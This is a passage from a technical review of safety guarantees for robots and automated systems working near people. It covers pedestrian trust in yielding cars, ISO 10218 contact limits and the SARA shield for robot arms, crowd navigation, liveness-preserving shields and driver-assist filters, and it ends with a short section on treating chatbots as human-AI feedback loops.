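A designer could use a measured response bound to decide how quickly to reduce the robot's caution, but the bound seems a poor basis for a guarantee wherever people choose between going and waiting. In those situations, it is safer to include both choices in the predicted region from the start, even though this makes the robot slower.

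### Taking priority from a car that always stops

People may also change how they respond as they learn what the machine will do. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) make a game-theory argument for this in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*. In their model, a pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing immediately, loses 1 by waiting, and loses far more in a crash. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the car yields more than 99.8% of the time, which corresponds to a crash being about a thousand times as bad as a wait. Few pedestrians would trust a human driver that much. A car programmed never to hit anyone passes the threshold, so pedestrians have a reason to step out whenever they like. Earlier work they cite makes the same argument about human drivers who meet automated cars at junctions.

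The model leaves out fines, manners and embarrassment, so Şahin and colleagues tested it in virtual reality. Thirty-six people played a game delivering pizza across a busy street. In each trial, a gap of about three seconds opened in the traffic, and the player could step out in front of the next car or wait for the road to clear. Automated cars always stopped when somebody stepped onto the road. Human drivers stopped only if the player signalled, and then only half the time. In urgent trials, players had to step out to earn a bonus point.

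Players crossed early in 71.4% of trials with an automated car and 57.4% with a human driver. About half of the crossings in front of human drivers came after the driver had agreed to stop. Şahin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the lower risk of a crash rather than to automation itself. Signs that somebody might enforce the rules, such as a police officer nearby, reduced early crossing in front of both kinds of car. The way people respond to a machine on a supervised ward might therefore not predict how they respond to it in an empty corridor.

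A human model should not use these percentages directly. The players were mostly young, could not be hurt, and rated the realism of the scene fairly low. They had also practised crossing in front of an automated car, so the experiment measures what people do once they know that a car will yield, not how long they take to learn this. Still, if a region did not already allow for people stepping out, another 14 in every 100 doing so would by themselves exceed a 10% failure allowance.

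Results are less consistent in "Wizard of Oz" experiments, where a human secretly drives a car that appears to be automated. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) cites one study that found people less comfortable crossing in front of such a car, and two that found they crossed much as they would in front of an ordinary one. Şahin and colleagues cite another in which people sometimes obstructed the car out of curiosity or deliberately stepped in front of it. The results may differ because a single encounter with an unfamiliar car gives people little chance to learn that it always stops.

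Many laboratory studies do not let pedestrians learn that an automated car will always yield. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports that the car could either yield or drive on in 71% of the scenarios it covers. Even so, pedestrians started crossing sooner when the car braked early or signalled that it would yield. Making a machine's caution easier to see can therefore change when people move, and a predictor calibrated beforehand would miss that change.

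### Growing complacent

*Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* found that driving style also affects trust. The study put 30 people in virtual reality with cars that drove defensively, normally or aggressively. Şahin and colleagues describe it as finding more trust in the defensive cars. Trust was strongly correlated with how long people spent jaywalking and how close they came to a collision. The correlation does not prove that trust caused the riskier crossings, but it fits the example of the nurse who walks closer to the delivery robot after several hundred uneventful encounters.

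*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* gives the clearest demonstration of complacency. In this pedestrian simulator study, the car had an external display that lit up when it was going to yield. After repeated exposure, people began to rely on the display and pay less attention to the car's movement. The researchers then made the display light up when the car was not going to stop, and some participants walked into its path and were hit. The researchers had expected misuse to depend on whether the display came on before or after the car began to brake, but the timing made little difference.

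Experience may affect people differently. *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) surveyed people before and after they crossed a virtual road with automated cars. Their change in attitude did not depend on age, gender or how much they usually walked. People who tended to cross aggressively even when the car signalled it would not yield were less likely to change their general view of automated cars. A response bound based on the average participant would probably underestimate this group.

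These experiments all involve pedestrians and cars. Someone who works alongside the same machine every day has more time to learn how it behaves and more reason to take shortcuts around it, so the effect could be larger in factories and hospitals.

The iterative methods have trouble with this kind of learning. The proof of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allows people to respond to a new plan, but assumes that the rule behind their responses stays fixed. If the plan does not change between episodes, the response term is zero, however much people have learned. Suppose the corridor robot has settled on a radius of 0.8 metres and keeps driving as before. As staff discover that it always gives way, more of them cut across its path. The engineers will see the errors grow at the next recalibration, but until then the robot's radius will cover too few people. Recalibrating more often shortens this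 period, but each round needs at least 150 encounters.

The engineers could add a separate allowance for learning and keep it even when the plan stays the same. To choose its size, they would need to follow the same people for months, from their first encounters with the robot until their habits settle, whereas the pizza game took about half an hour per person.

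## Robot arms that may touch people

A worker who has learned that a robot arm always stops will reach past it more often, and in many jobs the two have to share a bench anyway. In the machining cell, the scanner keeps the arm still while anyone is near the fixture. If the factory wants the worker to straighten one part while the arm fetches the next, the arm must either always stop before the worker reaches it or move gently enough that a collision causes no injury. In the second case, the guarantee limits how hard the arm may touch someone instead of ruling out contact.

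### Stopping before contact

Engineers call the first option speed and separation monitoring. The arm has to slow down or stop before its distance from a person falls below

S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_h + Z_r.

The first term is the distance the person covers at speed v_h while the arm reacts (T_r) and brakes to a stop (T_s). The second is the distance the arm covers at speed v_r before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_h and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm.

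An example arm moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The three allowances add up to 0.10 metres.

| Part of the distance | Person approaches at 1.6 m/s | Person approaches at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement over 0.4 s | 0.64 m | 0.20 m |
| Arm's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Arm's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
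| Allowances | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Total | 0.99 m | 0.55 m |

The person's assumed speed accounts for almost two thirds of the longer distance. If the designer assumes 0.5 m/s and the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the arm starts braking too late. With steady braking and exact measurements, the person and the arm collide after about 0.22 seconds, while the arm is still moving at 0.6 m/s.

The figure of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards around machines. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) applies it to every part of the body. That speed is a reasonable limit for someone walking, but a hand that darts out to catch a falling part can be faster.

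### Limiting the harm from contact

The second option is power and force limiting. The arm may be moving when it touches someone, provided the force, pressure or energy of the contact stays below a limit for that part of the body. The arm has to be slow enough before it touches anyone. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which arms that stopped only after a sensor detected contact reacted too slowly to reduce the first peak of force by much.

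How slow depends on whether the person can move away. In a free impact, the arm pushes the hand aside. In clamping, the hand is stuck between the arm and something solid, such as the bench, and the arm may go on pressing after the first peak. The shape of the tool matters too. These are some of the energy limits that Thumm and colleagues use, in joules:

| Body part | Blunt surface, free or clamped | Sharp edge, free | Sharp edge, clamped |
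|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

A mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², so each energy limit implies a top speed. In one test, the arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the point of contact, so a sharp-edged tool may move at up to 0.42 m/s if it could only knock a hand aside, but at no more than 0.10 m/s if it could trap the hand against the bench.

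A simpler rule is to keep the whole arm below 0.25 m/s. The 2024 draft of the industrial robot standard treated contact below that speed as safe, but only for blunt shapes. At 0.25 m/s, the arm described above has 0.13 joules of energy, which is more than six times the limit for clamping a hand with a sharp edge and slightly above the limit for a face. The draft also estimated the effective mass as half the robot's mass. Thumm and colleagues cite measurements showing that this estimate is wrong, because effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact.

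### What the 2025 standard requires

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who build robots into workplaces. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2011 edition of Part 2 named both methods but gave no details of how to apply them. A separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplied the details in 2016.

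Hartmann and colleagues describe ISO/TS 15066 as "fully absorbed" into the new Part 2, but in the standard's introduction, ISO (2025) claims only to have incorporated most of the specification's requirements. An integrator who worked from ISO/TS 15066 therefore has to check each rule against the new text. ANSI still sells the specification in its *Collaborative Industrial Robotic Package*, together with both 2025 parts.

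The annex with the separation distance is now normative, so anyone claiming to meet the standard has to follow it, while the annex with the contact limits, which cover 29 regions of the body, is informative, meaning guidance. Even so, Hartmann and colleagues consider the limits essential in practice because the binding text refers to them. Integrators must also measure contact forces and pressures, and specifically assess contact with the face and head. They have to choose the measurement points from experience, so they could miss the most dangerous one.

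ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because it considers that only a complete application can be collaborative. An arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper may be dangerous when it carries a sheet of metal. The standard covers only workplaces where everyone present is a working adult. It excludes healthcare, places open to the public, and the mobility of arms mounted on mobile platforms, so a hospital that put an arm on its delivery robot would need other standards.

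### Checking every movement for possible contact

Keeping an arm permanently slow enough for the worst kind of contact wastes time when nobody is near it or when nothing could trap them. Thumm and colleagues built a safety filter, the SARA shield, that reduces the speed only as far as the possible contact requires. It works on the same principle as the online verification of cars by Pek and Althoff, who is also one of its designers. In each control cycle, which lasts 6 milliseconds on the real arm, it goes through these steps:

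1. It takes the next step of the intended movement and adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path, ending in a standstill.
2. It computes the region that each body part could reach during that time at up to 1.6 m/s, allowing for measurement errors and delays, and the region that each link of the arm could occupy. If these regions never overlap, the movement passes.
3. Where they do overlap, it checks whether the arm could trap the body part against the surroundings or between two of its own links. It treats the contact as clamping unless it can rule this out.
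4. It compares the arm's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact.
5. If everything passes, the arm takes the intended step. Otherwise it carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed, or stays at its initial standstill if none has.

The third step makes the largest difference to the arm's speed. The filter can rule out clamping against the bench if the hand cannot reach the bench in time, if the gap between the arm and the bench stays wider than the hand, or if every point on that link is moving away from the bench. It has to check every point because a turning link can swing its far end towards the bench while its nearest point moves away. If the arm could trap several body parts together, such as one hand on top of the other, the filter adds up their thicknesses and applies the lowest of their limits.

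The energy check limits only the first peak of force. A stopped arm can keep pressing on a trapped hand, so it needs a separate reaction that relieves the pressure. In the tests, a force sensor on the tool triggered this reaction within a tenth of a second.

### How much faster the arm can work

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks in the arm's workspace, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. They simulated the arm moving between two places on the same tabletop under different filters. The table gives the average distance the arm covered along its path, as a percentage of what it would have covered without a filter. The last column shows whether each method is provably safe under the paper's assumptions.

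| Method | Blunt tool | Sharp tool | Provably safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59.2% | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming the person stands still | 83.4% | 80.4% | No |
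| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 92.5% | Yes |

The arm was kept still during the recordings, so nobody was reacting to it. In a live test with a moving arm and an edged tool, the shield reached 93.7% and stopping at the last moment reached 55.9%. The advantage therefore seems to hold when people know the arm is moving, at least in these tasks.

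Distinguishing free impacts from clamping raised the blunt-tool score from 82.3% to 92.6%, which is puzzling because the limits for a blunt tool are the same in both cases. The rule for several body parts may explain some of the increase. If the filter treats every contact as clamping, a hand near the face can make the face's low limit apply to both body parts.

Thumm and colleagues tested the energy limits themselves with a force gauge instead of people. They converted each limit T into a force with F = √(2KT), where K is the stiffness of the body part, and pressed the arm against the gauge, which imitated that stiffness. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. They had entered the position of the imaginary body part by hand, so this test did not cover the tracking of people.

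In tests of free impacts, the arm struck a pendulum 145 times, and the pendulum never gained more energy than the limit allowed. Thumm and colleagues argue that the arm's energy cannot have exceeded the pendulum's, but by conservation of energy it is the pendulum that cannot gain more than the arm had. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the arm could have exceeded the limit even when the pendulum did not. At higher speeds the pendulum gained much less than the limit, which they think may mean that the collision was not fully elastic. In that case some of the energy went into deforming the parts that collided, which would include flesh if the arm hit a person.

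The proof also assumes that people do not actively move into a harmful contact. The filter allows for a hand speed of 1.6 m/s when it calculates where the hand could be, but counts only the arm's energy when it calculates how hard the arm and hand could collide. At that speed, a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg, the typical value in the draft standard, has 0.77 joules of kinetic energy, more than the 0.49-joule limit for a blunt impact. A worker who swings round and hits a nearly stationary arm could therefore be hurt without the arm exceeding its limit. Most power and force limiting methods make this assumption, and an arm could probably prevent such a collision only by keeping its distance.

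### Using measured acceleration

When an arm does have to keep its distance, the assumption that everyone is approaching at 1.6 m/s costs a lot of time. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, replace it with a prediction from the person's measured speed and acceleration. Their barrier function is the smallest separation they expect while the arm stops, minus a required minimum of 0.25 metres. If both are approaching throughout, the smallest separation is

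d_min = d − (v_h·T + ½·a_h·T²) − (v_r·T_r + v_r²/(2·a_s)).

Here d is the current distance, a_h is the person's acceleration towards the arm, a_s is the arm's braking rate and T is the total time the arm needs to stop. In other cases the smallest separation occurs earlier, and the method also finds that moment.

They built two controllers around this function. One lets the arm dodge freely, and the other slows it along its path and limits how far it may stray. They compared both with a conventional controller that assumes a constant speed of 1.6 m/s and never leaves the path.

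| Measure | Conventional | Free to dodge | Kept near its path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps in 15,000 simulated seconds | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Waypoints reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
| Mean path error in simulation | Not applicable | 3.84 cm | 1.43 cm |
| Mean path error on a real UR10e arm | Not applicable | 2.32 cm | 1.13 cm |

Keeping the arm near its path reduced the mean error by about 51% on the real arm and by 63% in simulation, the figure that Parma and colleagues emphasise. Both figures measure how accurately the arm followed its path, not how safe it was. The increase from 41 laps to 789 is large, but the new controller, unlike the conventional one, both uses measured motion and may leave the path, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed. A comparison with a controller that used measured speed without acceleration would have shown what the acceleration adds.

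In a live test, the real arm sometimes kept moving towards the person while the barrier function was negative, meaning that the predicted separation was below the minimum. Parma and colleagues explain that the person's motion had changed faster than the estimate, and that the arm could not reverse immediately. They suggest increasing the minimum distance. Their conclusion that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety" therefore holds only if people keep accelerating as measured.

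The difference this makes can be calculated from their settings. An arm moving at 1 m/s reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s², so it needs 0.55 seconds and 0.35 metres to stop. With a fixed bound of 1.6 m/s on the person's speed, the arm must start responding when it is 1.48 metres from them. If the person is standing still, the new method lets it wait until 0.60 metres, which includes a minimum separation of 0.25 metres. If the person leans in just as the arm starts to respond, that separation prevents contact only up to a steady acceleration of about 1.65 m/s². At 3 m/s², they would cover about 0.45 metres in 0.55 seconds and touch the arm before it stopped. The controller updates its prediction 500 times a second, but the arm still needs 0.55 seconds to stop.

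Measured acceleration is therefore not a safe substitute for a bound on speed. Measurements can still shorten the distance if the designer assumes a worst case. For example, the filter could start from the person's measured speed and assume that they accelerate at up to 5 m/s² until they reach 1.6 m/s. A person who starts from a standstill could then cover 0.62 metres in 0.55 seconds, and the arm would have to start braking at 1.22 metres. This shortens the distance much less than the published method does, and the designer would need data to justify the 5 m/s².

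### Whose pain the limits describe

The contact limits come from two kinds of experiment. According to Thumm and colleagues, most of the research involves pressing or striking a person's trapped body part with a blunt object and asking when it starts to hurt. These studies broadly support the limits in the draft standard, but their results vary widely. For sharp tools, researchers damaged substitutes for human skin. The limits in the SARA shield depend on the assumption that human skin resembles that of animal dew claws. The studies behind them were designed to represent the human hand, but the shield uses the same clamping limits for sharp tools on the chest and face.

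The shield bases some of its limits on pain and others on skin damage, so in a free impact with a hand it allows 2.0 joules for a wedge but only 0.49 for a blunt surface. The wedge limit is meant to prevent injury, while the blunt limit is close to the onset of pain, so an arm can stay within the wedge limit and still cause pain. The shield also has only one limit for the face, with no separate limit for the eyes.

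The standard is written for working adults, so its limits may be too high for children or for patients with fragile skin. A worker who bruises easily or has an old wrist injury may also be hurt by a contact that most volunteers would tolerate, and someone with little feeling in their fingers may be slow to pull away. The shield's clamping check uses the 95th percentile of body measurements, so about one person in twenty exceeds the assumed thickness for any given body part. A gap classified as too wide to trap an arm could trap a thicker one. Thumm and colleagues assume that somebody will tell the system when an unusually large person is working beside the robot.

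A designer who doubts that a limit suits a particular worker can lower it with only a moderate loss of speed. Energy rises with the square of speed, so halving the energy limit reduces the permitted speed by about 29%. How far to lower the limit for a particular condition is a medical question that cannot be answered by testing healthy volunteers or animal tissue.

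## Keeping the machine useful and considerate when the filter intervenes

A robot arm can often keep working by moving more gently, but a safety filter on a mobile robot may leave it no option but to stop. An intervention can cause trouble even when the filter works correctly and upholds a guarantee that the machine will not hit anybody. A hospital delivery robot that stops in a doorway blocks the bed being wheeled behind it. A car that brakes for a pedestrian who was never going to cross surprises the driver following it. A driver may also steer against a filter that suddenly takes over the steering.

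### Why a robot freezes in a crowd

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops.

One cause is that predictions spread out over time. Suppose several people are walking side by side, with gaps of 1.6 metres between them, towards a robot 0.6 metres wide in a hospital lobby. The robot predicts each person separately, and each predicted region widens by 0.3 metres per second on either side. The gaps between the regions therefore shrink by 0.6 metres per second and are too narrow for the robot after about 1.7 seconds. If the robot needs three seconds to reach these people, its planner finds no path, although there is plenty of room. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion".

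Trautman and Patel argue in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* that a robot's model of a crowd has to include people's reactions to the robot, because more accurate prediction without them is not enough to keep it from freezing. Suppose the people in the lobby are only 0.5 metres apart. They would make room for somebody coming the other way, but a model that leaves out the robot predicts that they will keep that spacing. Even if it predicted perfectly how they walk when nobody is in their way, the planner would find no gap and the robot would freeze. A planner that knows people's paths in advance does at least as well as one that has to estimate them, so if the robot freezes even when the paths are known, more accurate estimates will not help.

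In their slides, Trautman and Patel reject designing a robot on the assumption that everyone will give way to whatever path it chooses, because this treats the crowd as if the robot controlled it. They say such a robot would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

The remedy is to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict everybody's path jointly. Each combination of paths has a probability proportional to

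p(f_R) · p(f₁) · … · p(fₙ) · ψ,

where f_R is the robot's path, f₁ to fₙ are the people's paths, and each p is the probability of that path on its own. The term ψ makes combinations less likely if they bring two members of the crowd close together. For each pair at each moment, it contains a factor of the form

1 − α·exp(−d²/(2h²)),

where d is the distance between them, h sets the size of the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, and then repeats the calculation.

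Suppose the corridor robot and a person are approaching each other along the centre line. Considered separately, each has a 60% chance of going straight on and a 40% chance of moving half a metre to their own right. With h at 0.5 metres and α at 1, and counting only the moment when they pass, the calculation gives:

| Combination | Predicted separately | Predicted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 36% | 0% |
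| Only the robot moves aside | 24% | 29% |
| Only the person moves aside | 24% | 29% |
| Both move aside | 16% | 42% |

The robot therefore moves aside, and the method assumes that the person will too. If the person goes straight on, the centres of the two pass only half a metre apart and they may well touch. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) points out that ψ takes no account of how flexible each person is. A nurse pushing a bed cannot step aside as easily as a visitor can. The model also treats passing on the left and on the right as equally acceptable, although most people prefer one side.

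In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested joint prediction in a university cafeteria, where a robot had to travel 6 metres through lunchtime crowds of five to thirty people. They completed 488 runs over about three months. A run was unsafe if the robot came within 1 metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. An operator then stopped the robot.

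| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Predicts jointly, with one known goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Predicts jointly, with several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |

The planner that predicted people separately tended to send the robot creeping along the walls, where its steering was not precise enough to avoid collisions. The researchers also tried a reactive planner that drove straight ahead at whatever speed was safe. It was safe by design, but it stopped moving forward above 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all the predictive planners consistently failed.

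The comparison strongly favours joint prediction, though the operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced the crowd. People also have to notice a robot before they can cooperate with it. In denser crowds, pedestrians overlooked the first version of the robot, so the researchers gave it a torso, a head and a sun hat. Joint prediction is a good way to propose actions, but the operator had to step in on almost a fifth of runs even with the best planner, so the robot still needs a filter to check them.

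### Putting learned behaviour inside a filter

A robot can also learn how to move among people from experience or demonstrations. Trautman and Patel's slides include tests of two planners trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. One froze, and the other kept moving but collided too often to be worth deploying. The tests compared these planners with the researchers' own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. A filter could prevent collisions like the second planner's, but it would not stop the first from freezing.

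Knödler has developed several parts of such a system. Her filter builds a barrier function by calculating where a given control policy would lead under the worst disturbance within a stated bound. She tested a practical approximation of it in simulation and on a real quadcopter. Separately, she developed a way to keep retraining a pedestrian predictor on the robot's observations without the predictor losing what it learned earlier. She leaves it to future work to put the filter around a socially trained policy that adapts in the same way.

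With that combination, engineers could retrain the policy without redoing the safety proof. However, the robot benefits from its training only if the filter allows the learned behaviour. People in a corridor often pass within a metre of each other, but the cautious barrier filter described earlier keeps the robot 2.5 metres from somebody standing still, so it would reject nearly every pass the robot had learned from people. A filter that narrows its assumptions as the robot observes the person would leave more room for learned behaviour. The belief-space filter works this way, and it allowed the robot to complete far more simulated crossings than its worst-case counterpart did.

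### Planning around the filter

An ordinary planner assumes that the robot will carry out its plan, even if the filter is likely to interrupt it. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) describes "filter-aware" planners, which predict the filter's interventions and try to avoid the disruptive ones. SHARP (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2022) is an example.

Suppose somebody ahead of the corridor robot will probably turn into a side corridor, but there is a 30% chance that they will carry straight on and the filter will hold the robot still for 12 seconds. Moving over to the wall now would avoid the stop but take 2 extra seconds. An ordinary planner ignores the possible stop and drives straight on. A filter-aware planner calculates that driving straight on would cause an average delay of 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 seconds, so it moves over. If the chance were 10%, the average delay would be 1.2 seconds and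 it would drive straight on.

If the 30% is wrong, the robot loses time but is no less safe, because the filter still checks every action. Moving over early is also more considerate, since the person can see what the robot is doing long before they meet.

### Shields that preserve progress

A filter can also block a task permanently if the designer's assumptions prove false. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a shield that repairs its own assumptions. "Liveness" is the requirement that something good eventually happens, such as every loaded part getting machined. GR(1) is a form of temporal logic that separates what the designer assumes about the surroundings from what the machine guarantees.

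Their main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, and must stay off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The shield can guarantee both only because the designer assumed that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the shield's behaviour is undefined. The repair then works as follows:

1. A monitor detects the violation, and the machine pauses normal operation.
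2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has just happened.
3. A second program checks whether the machine can still meet its guarantees under the weaker assumptions.
4. If it cannot, the learning program weakens the guarantees as well.
5. The second program computes a new shield.

Georgescu and colleagues tested the method on the mine pump and the Atari game *Seaquest*. They report near-optimal performance and "perfect logical compliance". This presumably means compliance with the repaired rules, so the machine could comply perfectly after dropping the most important guarantee. For example, when high water and methane occur together in the mine, the machine has to drop either the guarantee against flooding or the one against an explosion, which would be worse.

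The same problem would arise in the machining cell if a worker stayed inside longer than the designer had assumed. The repair should weaken the guarantee that the part is finished on time, never the guarantee that the arm stays still. Before using automatic repair around people, engineers would therefore have to mark the guarantees that the program may not weaken. The machine also needs a safe way to pause, because the monitor detects a violation only after it has happened.

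This shield keeps the task achievable but does not make the machine complete it. A robot could satisfy it by waiting forever. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that also pushes the machine towards its goal. Many learned policies give each action a probability and then pick one at random according to those probabilities. The shield raises the probabilities of actions that lead towards the goal, and an adjustable parameter sets how strongly it does so. An operator could use a low setting in ordinary conditions and a high one when the robot has to reach its charger before the battery runs out.

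Anand and colleagues demonstrate the shield on a simulated robot in a grid of cells. A liveness guarantee sets no deadline, so in a real corridor "eventually" could mean in an hour. The guarantee also depends on people not blocking the way, as does the proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a robot can get across an intersection.

### Taking control from a driver

In assisted driving, the actions that a filter checks come from a person, who will notice when the car does something else. Oh and colleagues compared two filters in a realistic racing simulator. Both use the same neural network, which estimates a safety value V(x) for the current state x and a value Q(x, u) for taking action u there. The "last-resort" filter leaves the driver in full control until V falls to zero, then replaces their steering and pedal inputs with the best escape it has learned. The smooth filter picks the action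 closest to the driver's that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ c·V(x).

Oh and colleagues set c to 0.7, so the safety value can fall by at most 30% in one control step. At 30 steps a second, it can still fall by up to 88% in a fifth of a second, which lets people drive close to the limit.

Eighty-three people each drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes under one of three conditions, then another five without help. In the middle session, 29 had the smooth filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had no filter. The researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance, so that expecting help would affect all three groups alike.

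Drivers with the smooth filter hardly ever left the track or hit the other car. They had significantly fewer of these failures than unassisted drivers. They also had fewer than drivers with the last-resort filter, but this difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in collisions alone.

The smooth filter intervened during 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its average change to the driver's input was about 40% smaller. It also produced significantly less jerk (abrupt change in acceleration). Drivers with the smooth filter felt more in control, rated the drive as smoother and were more satisfied than those with the last-resort filter. Choosing a filter only by how rarely it intervened would therefore have favoured the one drivers liked less.

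Oh and colleagues also conclude that the smooth filter does not reduce drivers' sense of control or comfort compared with no filter. The evidence for this is weaker. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness. The differences were not significant, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest reduction in either. The simulator also did not move, so people could judge smoothness only from the screen and the controls.

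Another result is too unreliable to use. Participants rated the last-resort filter as less predictable than the unassisted group rated an assistant it didn't have. Each person answered two oppositely worded questions about predictability, and the answers hardly agreed. Their consistency score was 0.175, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

The study also compared lap times. In the middle session, only the group with the smooth filter averaged under three minutes. When the researchers switched the filters off, both assisted groups slowed down, while the unassisted group kept improving. None of these differences was significant, but they fit the researchers' concern that drivers may come to rely on the filter and learn less.

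The safety results are also purely empirical, because Oh and colleagues did not verify the neural network. The smooth filter was not safe enough when it could search all possible actions, so they restricted it to blends of the driver's input and the learned escape. The network's estimates must therefore have been wrong for some actions outside those blends.

### Choosing a fallback action

A fallback action has to leave the machine somewhere it can safely stay until it can continue or somebody helps. For the corridor robot, stopping is usually enough, but Trautman and colleagues found that people cannot tell whether a completely stopped robot is waiting for them or switched off. When a collision was imminent, their cooperative robot stopped driving forwards but kept turning on the spot to look for a way through. People could see that it was trying to get past, although one person made a game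 of staying in front of it.

A blocked robot can also ask people to make room. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes an earlier system that could move, speak, pull in its arm or touch people to clear its path. The system reportedly solved the freezing problem and improved people's impressions of the robot. In a hospital, speech seems a better first choice than touch, because some patients are frail or unsteady.

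Stopping on a road with traffic can itself cause an accident. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with another car 60 metres behind it at the same speed that can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the first car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the driver behind must react within about 1.4 seconds to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, they have about 4.5 seconds. The filter should therefore start slowing the car early and gently whenever the hazard ahead allows it. A car standing in a traffic lane is still in danger, which is why Pek and Althoff count standing still as safe only where the car is allowed to stop. If the nearest such place is the hard shoulder, the fallback must include driving there, and the filter must check that the car can reach it before allowing the car to continue.

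A legged robot that freezes mid-step on a stair may fall on the person below it. Its fallback should be to finish the step and lower itself into a stable position, and the filter should let it start each step only if it can do this. The designer also has to decide what happens if the power fails, because a robot that needs its motors to balance can fall when they shut off.

An arm holding a load must keep its grip when it stops. A 10 kg part that falls 1 metre lands with about 98 joules of energy, 200 times the limit that the SARA shield uses for blunt contact with a hand. If the arm and a worker are carrying a panel together, an abrupt stop could pull the worker off balance, so the arm should slow gradually and keep holding its share of the weight. If the arm has trapped somebody's hand, it has to relieve the pressure without dropping the load.

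Somebody may then have to take over, and the fallback must keep everyone safe until they do. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 150 metres while an inattentive driver takes five seconds to look up and understand the situation. The car must therefore be able to reach a safe place by itself if the driver does not respond. The racing results also suggest that drivers who have long relied on the filter may have had little practice with the situations where they must take over.

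A remote operator could take over a mobile robot. In the cafeteria, six people took turns driving the robot by remote control and did better than the autonomous planners at every crowd density, though they found the densest crowds extremely difficult. But they could see the robot directly, which an operator in another building could not. The hospital would also need enough operators. If each of its 20 robots froze for three minutes an hour, one operator would have no spare time, and whenever two robots froze at once, one would be left blocking the corridor.

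## Conversational and software agents

The guarantees so far limit collisions and contact forces. A chatbot can harm someone without touching them, for example by giving advice that costs them their savings, and a software agent can delete or publish their files by mistake. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, argue that engineers should analyse these systems in the same way as robots among people. The system's output affects what the user does next, which affects the system's next output, so judging whether a reply is safe requires considering what may follow from it.

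### A conversation as a feedback loop

In this model, the state combines the situation in the world, the user's beliefs and intentions, and the system's internal representation of the conversation so far. The system has direct access only to that representation. The system's actions are its replies, while the user's actions include asking a question, rating an answer or buying something.

Bajcsy and Fisac define harm as the violation of a critical need, such as the need to avoid injury or financial ruin. They treat these needs as hard limits and a user's other preferences as goals to pursue within them. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl does no immediate harm, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. The safe reply is to tell the child from the start to take a microwave-safe bowl.

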